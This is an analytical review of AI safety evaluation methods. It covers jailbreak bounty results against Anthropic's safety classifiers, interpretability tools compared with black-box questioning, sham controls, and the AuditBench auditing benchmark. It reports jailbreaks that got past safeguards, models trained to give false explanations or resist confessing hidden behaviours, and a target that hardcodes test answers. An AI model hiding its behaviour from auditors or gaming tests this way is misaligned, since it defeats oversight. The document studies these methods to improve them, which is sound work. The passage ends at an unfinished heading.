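The final system refused only 0.05% of real traffic and needed far less computation than the others. The researchers estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours attacking it.

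Discovery times are harder to interpret. The four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates, and the one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk failures of the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one for the final system took 30.

The paper points out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But a minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries grows, so a system with one failure has an advantage over a system with 13. By average time, the final system looks slightly weaker than the two-stage one, though neither comparison means much with a single failure.

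An attack that gets past the safeguards may also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would give about 25%. A success rate based only on whether the model complied would make these two attacks look equally serious.

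Anthropic finds the variation itself concerning, because attackers could probably develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Requiring answers to have at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers should exclude some of the weakest ones. It is less clear how well this requirement excludes detailed but wrong answers.

A footnote further qualifies the zeros in the last column. According to it, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries, so their failure to find any for the final system in about a third as many queries is weak evidence that none exist.

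### Too few failures to compare

The exchange classifier's rate of high-risk failures was less than half that of the last-generation system. The two systems had 15 such failures between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each failure would have had a 24.5% chance of occurring on the exchange classifier. The chance of two or fewer occurring there is

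0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

A difference this large in the exchange classifier's favour would therefore appear about 25% of the time by luck alone. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the data are compatible with the exchange classifier being anywhere from twice as vulnerable to far more robust.

The same calculation gives 11% for the two-stage system and 15% for the final one, each compared with the last generation. Combined, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and the chance of seeing so few drops to about 4.5%. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, but little evidence about which of them is best. If the two-stage and final systems were equally vulnerable, the final one would have at most one of their six failures about half the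 time.

These calculations assume that failures occur independently, but a skilled participant who has found one attack may quickly find a second. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

The conditions also changed between campaigns. The systems guarded different models, although the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that the classifier matters more than the model it guards. For the two later systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants test questions with their grading criteria, raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. They also stopped deducting credits for queries.

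Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the later systems look weaker than they are. Others could make them look stronger. For example, people who can send queries for free may send more unpromising ones, which lowers failures per query even if the system is no harder to break. The published totals don't show which effect was larger.

More red-teaming would reduce the uncertainty, but severe failures require many more queries than mild ones. Researchers would need about 2.6 million queries per system to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new system has halved the last-generation rate of severe failures. For a mild failure that occurs in 1% of queries, they would need about 5,000 per system.

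An easier improvement would be to report how many attacks succeeded on at least one question, at least two, and so on up to eight. The lower thresholds would give researchers many more successful attacks to compare. These counts would be useful only if systems that allow fewer partial successes also allow fewer complete ones, and researchers would have to check that against the few complete successes they have.

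## Interpretability tools against black-box questioning

Red-teaming tools and plain sampling both work with a model's responses. An interpretability tool also reads activations or weights, and its developer usually claims that this reveals something questions would not. A fair test therefore compares the tool with someone who questions the same model as well as they can. If the questioning is weak, the tool gets credit for information that better questions would have revealed.

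### The elicitation confounder

Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, meaning an apparent gain from reading a model's internals that better questioning alone would also have produced. They designed their Pando benchmark to measure it. Its 720 models are copies of Gemma 2 2B that make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each copy follows its own hidden rule, which depends on one to four of the ten input fields. For example, a copy might break the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70.

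A third of the copies learned to give the true reasons for their decisions. Another third learned to give false reasons, naming only fields that their rule ignores, and the rest got no training in explanation. The investigator always sees ten of the target's decisions, picked at random, and predicts 90 others. In the baseline condition it sees nothing else. In the other conditions it also gets either one tool's output for the same ten inputs or the target's own explanation. The researchers obtain this explanation by starting the target's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because".

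The table shows the share of correct predictions. Relevance patching and gradient attribution both score how much each field contributed to the answer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each with a short label. Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another as the model produces its answer.

| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
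|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

The first column shows the effect of the confounder. Relevance patching beats the ten decisions alone by 6.4 percentage points, and a developer who made only this comparison could report a clear gain. But asking the model for its reasons adds 8.8 points, which puts the tool 2.4 points behind good questioning. When the explanations are false, asking lowers the investigator's performance, and relevance patching is 5.6 points ahead of the investigator that asked and 3.7 points ahead of the one that didn't.

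Zhong and colleagues report a gain of 3 to 5 points from the two gradient-based methods when explanations are missing or false. Sparse autoencoders gave no gain in any column, and circuit tracing ranged from 2.3 points below the baseline to 0.5 above it.

To find out why, the researchers examined what made each tool's scores vary. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation depended on whether a field was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, which translates each layer's activations into words, 2% depended on this and 47% on which field it was. The logit lens could show that the model had read the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

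### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain. Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Then

best accuracy with *W* − best accuracy without *W* ≤ √(½ × I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the decisions, the explanation and the new input. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

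The proof starts with the best possible guesser, which always picks the more likely answer. Its accuracy is therefore one half plus the average distance between the probability it assigns to "yes" and one half. Seeing the tool's output changes that probability, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how large this change can be for a given amount of information in the output.

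If the tool's output only repeats what the investigator could already work out, it adds no information and the largest possible gain is zero. Otherwise the limit is loose. A gain of 5 points requires at least 0.005 nats per decision, which is less than a hundredth of a bit, and a tool that supplies a tenth of a bit could add up to 19 points. The formula therefore rules out a useful gain only for tools that are almost entirely redundant.

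It also applies only to the best possible guesser. A real investigator that makes poor use of its information can benefit from a tool even if the tool adds no new information. For example, scores that highlight three fields might help a language model notice a pattern already present in the ten decisions. The tool would be useful to that investigator, but a better solver could get the same gain without internal access.

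### A solver with no internal access

Zhong and colleagues included such a solver, tree_vote, an ordinary program that searches for simple decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and combines their votes on each new case.

| Gain over the baseline | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree_vote | +3.3 points | +2.1 points | +3.5 points |
| Gradient attribution | +2.8 points | +2.9 points | +2.6 points |
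| Relevance patching | +6.4 points | +4.7 points | +3.7 points |

The program gets 45% of relevance patching's gain when the models give no explanations and 95% when they give false ones. It also beats gradient attribution in two of the three columns. Much of the gain credited to internal access could therefore have come from better reasoning about the same ten decisions.

This comparison favours tree_vote, because its designers built in the fact that the hidden rules are decision trees, a hint that an auditor of a real model would not have. Relevance patching is also better at identifying which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues score this with F1, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. The baseline without explanations scored 61.6%, tree_vote 68.0% and relevance patching 78.4%, so tree_vote achieved 38% of the tool's gain. Accuracy alone does not measure this part of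 the tool's contribution, because an investigator that knows the right fields can still predict badly if it has to guess the thresholds.

Asking more questions can also replace some of what the tool provides. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led the baseline by about 10 points in the two setups without true explanations, and the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. An auditor who can get another decision for a fraction of a cent would normally ask for more than ten. They could also choose the inputs, which are random in Pando. Zhong and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations, along with its small model and artificial rules.

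Tuning may have favoured the tools as well. The researchers had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 improving the investigator that used internal access. The agent tried 78 variants, and the investigator ended 1 to 2 points above relevance patching. Some of the improvements, such as having a program propose candidate rules and prompting the investigator to verify them, don't require internal access and might have helped the baseline too.

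### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

The largest published gain from internal access comes from a different task, working out what someone has trained a model to do. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 pieces of random web text before and after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). They subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results.

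They then interpret these average differences in two ways. One method translates a difference into words. The other adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which pushes the answers towards the fine-tuning material. For example, when a model trained on false facts about baking was steered this way and asked for a joke, it gave a method for baking a cake.

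An investigator agent based on GPT-5 received these readings for 33 models with a planted fact, habit or secret. It could also send five prompts to each model and its original version. The strongest baseline agent could send 50 prompts and saw the models' normal answers to the same ordinary requests. A grading model scored each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5.

| | Chat only, 50 prompts | Activation differences, 5 prompts | Absolute gain | Ratio |
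|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or above) | 39% | 91% | +52 points | 2.3 |
| Specific details identified (grade 4 or above) | 1% | 30% | +29 points | 30 |

Minder and colleagues describe the second row as "over 30 times better". That ratio is fragile because, with 33 models and five runs each, 1% is probably one or two runs. A single extra success for the baseline would cut the ratio by a third or a half. The absolute gains are much more robust, and they appeared even though the baseline had ten times as many prompts.

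The number of prompts is only part of what makes a baseline strong. The chat-only agent had to guess what to ask about, and 50 prompts may not be enough when the secret could concern cakes, cats or drug approvals. The agent did very well on models trained to play a word-guessing game, because those models mention the game openly.

### A more systematic way to question models

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough approach in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They sent 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of a model and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. They grouped similar differences and summarised each group. They compared this with a method that passed the same answers through a separate "reader" model and applied a sparse autoencoder to the reader's activations. The differences reported by the two methods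 were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts, and the language-model method gave more general descriptions.

Neither method reads the internals of the models it compares. The sparse autoencoder analyses only the activations of the model that reads their answers. The tie is therefore between two ways of analysing outputs. It does not show that simple methods also match activation differences, as the paper's title could suggest, and it does not contradict the result of Minder and colleagues.

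It does suggest a stronger baseline for them. Kempf and colleagues tested a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on risky financial advice, which appears to be among the 33. Both output-only methods noticed its harmful advice, and noticing it would probably earn at least a 2 on the five-point scale. The difference showed up in only 3.4% of the new prompts. At that rate, 50 random prompts would reveal it fewer than two times on average and miss it 18% of the time, while 1,000 would reveal it about 34 times. Some of the chat-only agent's failures may therefore be due to too few prompts.

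Another model in the same study supports the case for internal access. Kempf and colleagues took a version of Gemma 2 trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method detected this, because the assumption never surfaced in the answers to their prompts. Kempf and colleagues say a method with internal access could plausibly have found it. To measure how much activation differences add, researchers would have to test them against the 1,000-prompt method on the same models, with the same total computation.

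Even a large gain in that test might apply only to unusual models. The traces arise because all the fine-tuning examples share a subject. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training examples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training examples, none of their agents averaged above grade 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic targets for testing tools and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible.

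### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues used no planted behaviour in the test mentioned earlier, where reading activations did not help an agent predict the effect of editing a prompt. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's answers to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

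In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about a script with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

A predictor agent reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 points. To keep the labels clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or at most 15. Besides a sparse autoencoder, they tested an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim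 as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The extra tuning effort went into the tools, so unequal tuning can't explain the result. The researchers revised the prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight. When they varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, the score with Opus changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

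The main problem was that the tools rarely connected cause and effect. The natural-language autoencoder often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. It gave weaker hints for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so the hints were somewhat informative. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by just 0.001, because the transcript already contained nearly all of that information.

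Sometimes the tool's descriptions misled the predictor. When asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with narrowly trained models is that a planted secret tends to show up in activations as a concept absent from the prompt, so an agent can look for whatever seems out of place. An ordinary mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt itself, so the cause doesn't stand out.

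*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found similar redundancy in an older test of tools that put activations into words, where the task was to recover facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two tools was right 64% of the time, and so was the same model when given only the input text. The other tool was right 38% of the time, even with a separate try at every layer. When the describing model had knowledge that the target lacked, its descriptions often contained that knowledge instead of the target's. Minder and colleagues largely avoid the redundancy with the input text because their web text was unrelated to the planted subjects.

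### Why the result may not carry over

Karvonen and colleagues call their test a proxy. Anyone who can query the model could make the edit and see what happens, so a tool that predicted the outcome would have little practical use. Developers use interpretability tools mostly when no such check is available.

In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues describe other ways the test differs from real investigations. Most behaviours that CHIVE finds are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards tend to cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. The model may represent such behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for a tool to read. Investigators can also focus on unusually specific or surprising tool outputs, while the test averages over all outputs.

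System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, rather than what would have changed its behaviour. One example is the claim that a model regarded its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. The researchers accept that detecting such a belief can be valuable in itself. But they point out that the claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without the belief, and their test examines causal claims of this kind.

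They observe that most system-card case studies lack a transcript-only comparison, and the same is true of these claims. They suggest separating what a reader can see in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. A tool that confirms what a reader already suspects can still be useful, but its developer can't count the whole conclusion as uplift.

Some developers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses, which investigators can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every combination of model and case.

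This is a useful baseline that few case studies include, but four cases is a small sample. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the answers, which may have influenced the wording. The test does not cover uses such as scanning thousands of transcripts for something odd, where there is no behaviour to describe yet.

### Sham controls

A transcript-only baseline shows whether a tool helps, but not whether the help comes from the model's internals. Extra text might prompt an agent to think longer, or a plausible description might make it more confident. A sham control replaces the tool's output with output from a random or untrained source and keeps everything else the same. The gain then splits into two parts:

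score with tool − score without = (score with tool − score with sham) + (score with sham − score without)

Part of a tool's effect comes from what its real output contains, and part comes from receiving any output of that kind. Either part can be negative. Gemini's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. If descriptions taken from unrelated conversations lowered the score just as much, it would be likely that the extra text had distracted Gemini. If they didn't, the real descriptions must have misled it.

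Researchers can build a sham in several ways, and each tests a different explanation.

| Sham | What stays the same | What a tie with the real tool suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Real outputs shuffled between cases | Format, length and style | The output says nothing specific about the case |
| The same tool applied to an untrained model | The tool and the input text | The result does not depend on what the model learned |
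| Random answers for the tool to learn | The model and the tool's capacity | The tool can memorise the answers by itself |

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses shuffled descriptions and a sparse autoencoder with random features as baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using untrained models. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper lists several families of interpretability tools that have similarly produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

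Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. Researchers commonly score a feature's description by checking whether another model can use it to predict where the feature is active. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones. They fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each word of the input with fresh noise, which suggests that much of the apparent structure comes from the text.

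The trained models differed from the random ones in a way the scores did not capture. Their features became less tied to individual words in later layers, while the random models' features mostly kept responding to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend using random baselines together with better measures of how abstract a feature is, but they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real.

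In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but held one component of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values while training the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 for isolating single concepts, compared with 0.72. They scored slightly higher than fully trained ones on targeted edits to a model's knowledge, at 0.73 compared with 0.72.

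The near-tie shows that the usual scores are poor evidence that a tool has found the model's real concepts. It does not make the fully trained versions worthless, because the partly random ones still learned something. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four designs recovered at most 9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

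Probes are small classifiers that predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Researchers test them with random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) randomly assigned each word a tag and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

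| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the second scores nearly as well on a meaningless one. Its 97.3% on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents this control as the baseline for probes.

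Random tags are an imperfect control because they change more than one thing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so memorisation is the best strategy for the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. The control score therefore depends partly on the model, so subtracting it does not cleanly remove the probe's own contribution.

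Passing a sham control is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and that each might beat a random one.

### When there is no behavioural check

Defenders of interpretability can reply that these comparisons test the tools where they are needed least. An auditor who can question the model, edit the prompt or sample a thousand answers will often learn enough from its behaviour. These methods may fail if the model suspects that it is being tested and doesn't say so, or holds an assumption that never shows in its answers. Karvonen and colleagues, who found no uplift, still consider the tools valuable because no other method provides evidence about internal states.

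Pando offers some support for this reply. Models that had learned to give false explanations had not thereby learned to hide their real reasons from relevance patching. With these models, the investigator that read the explanations named the decoy fields 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The investigator with relevance patching named them 5.7% of the time, close to its chance rate of 5.1%.

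The reply is convincing about where internal evidence would be most valuable, but it doesn't show that the evidence is reliable. Nobody can tell when the tool is wrong if no behavioural check exists. A tool might report that a model knows it is being tested simply because the prompt looks like a test. Karvonen and colleagues would therefore treat causal claims based on such readings as suggestive until the tools do better on cases researchers can check.

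If a tool indicates that a model behaved as it did because it suspected it was being tested, researchers can sometimes partly check this by suppressing the corresponding pattern of activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They also need to suppress a sham pattern for comparison, since almost any interference can disrupt a model. Minder and colleagues used the difference between the activations at two random positions in ordinary chats as their sham, because a completely random pattern might have no effect on the model. In two of three models, removing the sham patterns had almost no effect, while removing the real traces of fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In the third, removing the sham patterns also had a noticeable effect, but removing the real traces had a much larger effect on that data.

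## When the user of the tool is an AI agent

A tool helps only if its user reads the output and draws the right conclusion. In large tests of auditing tools, the user is usually an AI agent, and its habits affect the result. The agent may fail to use a good tool, or do well with a mediocre one that comes with extra help.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 in four ways, which gives 56 target models. Two of the ways used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other two used 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the behaviour. During an audit, a system prompt tells every target that it is PRISM-4.

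Many of these models named their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers hardened them against confessing. An automated red team extracted confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote the replies to remove the confessions. The milder form of hardening trained the target on the rewritten replies. The stronger form, called KTO, also trained it to avoid the originals. On the first release of the models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the stronger form cut confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% for document-trained targets, and from 9% to 1% for conversation-trained ones.

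The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, keeps a log and writes a file on each behaviour it suspects. It receives automated instructions to keep exploring even if it already has a likely answer. When it reaches its 25,000-token limit, it deletes all but its ten best candidates. The judge is instructed to reject vague descriptions. The baseline is ordinary chat access, which includes setting system prompts, and 12 other conditions each add one tool. Each condition gets 16 runs per target, for a total of 896.

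### Results by tool

Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the target. Prefilling forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, outside any conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues tested two versions of each. In one, the agent wrote every input itself. In the other, an auxiliary model (also Haiku 4.5) wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs per call, and the agent got back all of the target's answers.

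| Way of sampling the target | Agent writes the inputs | Auxiliary model writes the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | Not tested |
| Prefilling | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6% |
| User sampling | 34.5–35.0% | 53.2% |
| Text completion | 34.5–35.0% | 58.0% |

With 896 runs, chance alone can move a success rate by about 3 points either way, so the four results in the middle column are practically the same. The other sampling methods helped only when the auxiliary model wrote the inputs.

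None of the five white-box tools matched the results in the right-hand column. The best were activation oracles and a form of steering that adds a fixed pattern to the target's activations. On the easiest group of targets, each of these two beat chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group. Honesty steering came last, at 22.3%.

### Results by type of target

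Success rates differed greatly depending on how the target was trained. Text completion with an auxiliary model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets with milder hardening and 82.6% on those with stronger hardening. The four groups are the same size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained targets. Nearly all of the tool's 22.5-point gain therefore comes from the document-trained half of the benchmark.

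A likely reason is that text completion suits the way those targets learned. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour may write another such document when given the opening of a memo or report. Few real flaws would come from training on documents that describe them, so the 31% may be a better guide to how well the tool would work on an ordinary model.

In the hardest group of targets, which combined training on conversations with the stronger hardening, 9 of the 12 tools scored below chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that tools with little to offer on these targets distract the agent. But the count by itself is weak evidence of harm. If no tool had any effect, chat alone would be one of 13 equivalent conditions and would rank in the top four 31% of the time by chance. The result is better evidence that most of the tools gave no substantial help.

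### What a tool reveals and what the agent concludes

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between the evidence a tool produces and the agent's success the tool-to-agent gap. They give three causes.

Agents underuse tools. With user sampling, the agent typically made 5 to 10 calls and then went back to chatting, even when its instructions told it to use the tool often. With prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have said anyway. The auxiliary model made up for this when the target was one that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. In some of the many sampled user messages, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated such users. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained target and all 16 on a conversation-trained one, while the agent with chat alone rarely did.

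Tools also distract agents from methods that would have worked. In one condition, giving the agent summaries of 50 Petri conversations with the target lowered the agent's overall success rate to 30.9%. The table shows two behaviours where the effect was large.

| Behaviour | Chat alone | With Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
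| Both | 77 of 128 runs | 78 of 128 runs |

The agent gained 24 successes on one behaviour and lost 23 on the other, because it relied on the summaries instead of exploring for itself. If it had kept the better result on each behaviour, it would have succeeded in 101 runs. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because the steered targets often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued these false admissions.

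The third cause is that recognising relevant evidence is easier than forming the right hypothesis from it. One target writes code that hardcodes the expected answers to particular test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code but did not check for hardcoded answers.

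### Why a stand-alone score is not uplift

To reduce the cost of developing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also scored them without the agent. In one test, a judge that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each output would help an auditor who didn't. In the other, Haiku 4.5 read a batch of outputs and made ten guesses. Both tests are useful for choosing between versions of a tool, but neither measures uplift. In the first, no user has to form a hypothesis, and a judge who knows the answer may see clues that an auditor would miss. The second has a user but doesn't compare the result with what that user could have learned by chatting. Neither test accounts for the exploration an agent gives up to use the tool, which is how Petri lost 23 successes.

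*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small trained add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With the add-on attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench targets (89%) gave a correct description at least once, but the standard agent with access to the add-on succeeded in 59% of runs. The 89% is a poor measure of the tool's value to an auditor, because producing one correct description among many wrong ones is a much lower standard than leading an agent to the right answer.

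Even when a tool is reported to have succeeded, its results need to be compared with those of other tools. Sheshadri and colleagues present sparse autoencoders as decisive on a target model that is sceptical of AI regulation. These are the results for that target, which was trained on documents and had milder hardening.

| Tool added to chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 16 |
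| Sparse autoencoder | 3 of 16 |
| Steering based on prefills | 5 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| User sampling with auxiliary model | 16 of 16 |

If the sparse autoencoder made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 11% of the time. The activation oracle's gain is far too large to be luck, but a tool with no internal access did at least as well. The researchers also used this target and 11 others to choose filters and settings for their tools. All 12 count towards the overall averages, so those averages may slightly overstate how the tools would do on unfamiliar targets.

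### Help with using a tool

The auxiliary model is a confounder because it changes how many inputs the target receives, how varied they are and who or what writes them. Its instructions also contain expert advice, such as starting a text with "INTERNAL MEMO:" or cutting off a sentence just before a sensitive detail. Each of these could raise the success rate even if prefilling, user sampling and text completion contributed nothing.

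Filling the empty cell in the first table would separate the two effects. In that condition, an auxiliary model would write 100 ordinary chat prompts per call, with the same kind of hints and advice, and the agent would read the answers. AuditBench doesn't include this condition; its three auxiliary-model tools all use special sampling formats. If bulk chat reached 50%, most of the gain would come from the auxiliary model. If it stayed near 35%, the gain would come from the sampling formats.

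We have some reason to expect bulk chat to do well. If every prompt had a 2% chance of producing a confession, a batch of 100 would contain at least one 87% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because the chance varies between targets and some of the confessions counted in that 2% may have depended on prefills. The agent would also have to tell true confessions from false ones. Even so, an agent that writes its prompts one at a time is much less likely to see a confession at all.

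The missing condition also affects the comparison between black-box and white-box tools. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle each returned a fixed report on 50 standard prompts, and the agent could not use them to investigate a specific hypothesis. The auxiliary-model tools accepted a hint and produced new results each time. AuditBench compares black-box tools that had extra help with white-box tools that mostly had a different, less flexible kind of help, so it does not show that black-box access is better in general.

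### What the 25,000 tokens leave out

The token limit covers only what the agent itself writes, so it excludes the target's answers and any prompts an auxiliary model writes. If a chat prompt takes 50 tokens, writing 100 of them uses a fifth of the agent's budget. With an auxiliary model, the agent can write a one-line hint and receive 100 answers of up to 128 tokens each. That is up to 12,800 tokens from the target in one call, plus everything the auxiliary model wrote.

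The Petri condition leaves out even more computation. Before the audit began, the researchers ran about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns with each target and had Claude Sonnet 4 score them. The agent still did worse than with chat alone, so extra computation does not guarantee a gain, but a buyer still pays for it. An equal-budget comparison would add up the cost, at market prices, of the tokens used by the agent, the auxiliary model, the target and any judge, and give the chat-only agent the same budget.

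Shenoy and colleagues' add-on involves a different kind of hidden work. They built nearly 600 models with known behaviours to train and refine the version they tested on AuditBench. They acknowledge that this upfront work is substantial and point out that applying the finished add-on to further models takes little.

### Ten guesses with no access

Some of the 35.5% may come from guessing. The agent knows that someone has planted a concerning behaviour, and it has ten guesses. The 14 behaviours include three well-known worries about chatbots: flattery, encouraging emotional attachment, and agreeing with users who are wrong. AuditBench has no condition in which the agent guesses without talking to the target.

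If a list of ten guesses always included those three and no other matches, it would score 3 out of 14, or 21%. The 22.5-point gain from text completion would be unchanged, but chat would have added 14 points to guessing and text completion 37, or 2.6 times as much, whereas their raw success rates differ by a factor of 1.63. Honesty steering, at 22.3%, would score barely higher than guessing without contacting the target.

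The true floor could be lower, because the judge rejects vague answers and some behaviours are hard to guess. With chat alone, for example, the agent never named the scepticism about regulation in its 16 runs on the target above. The floor would be easy to measure. A model with no access can't tell the targets apart, so researchers would only need to collect some lists of ten guesses from it and score each list against all 14 behaviours.

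AuditBench also doesn't penalise false alarms, because every target has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. This matters for the introspection add-on, which Shenoy and colleagues say often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. In a test for deliberate underperformance, it reported the behaviour in 33.0% of responses from models that had it and 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that didn't. An auditor who must decide whether a model has any hidden flaw would need a test that includes models without one.

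### Targets hardened against one kind of method

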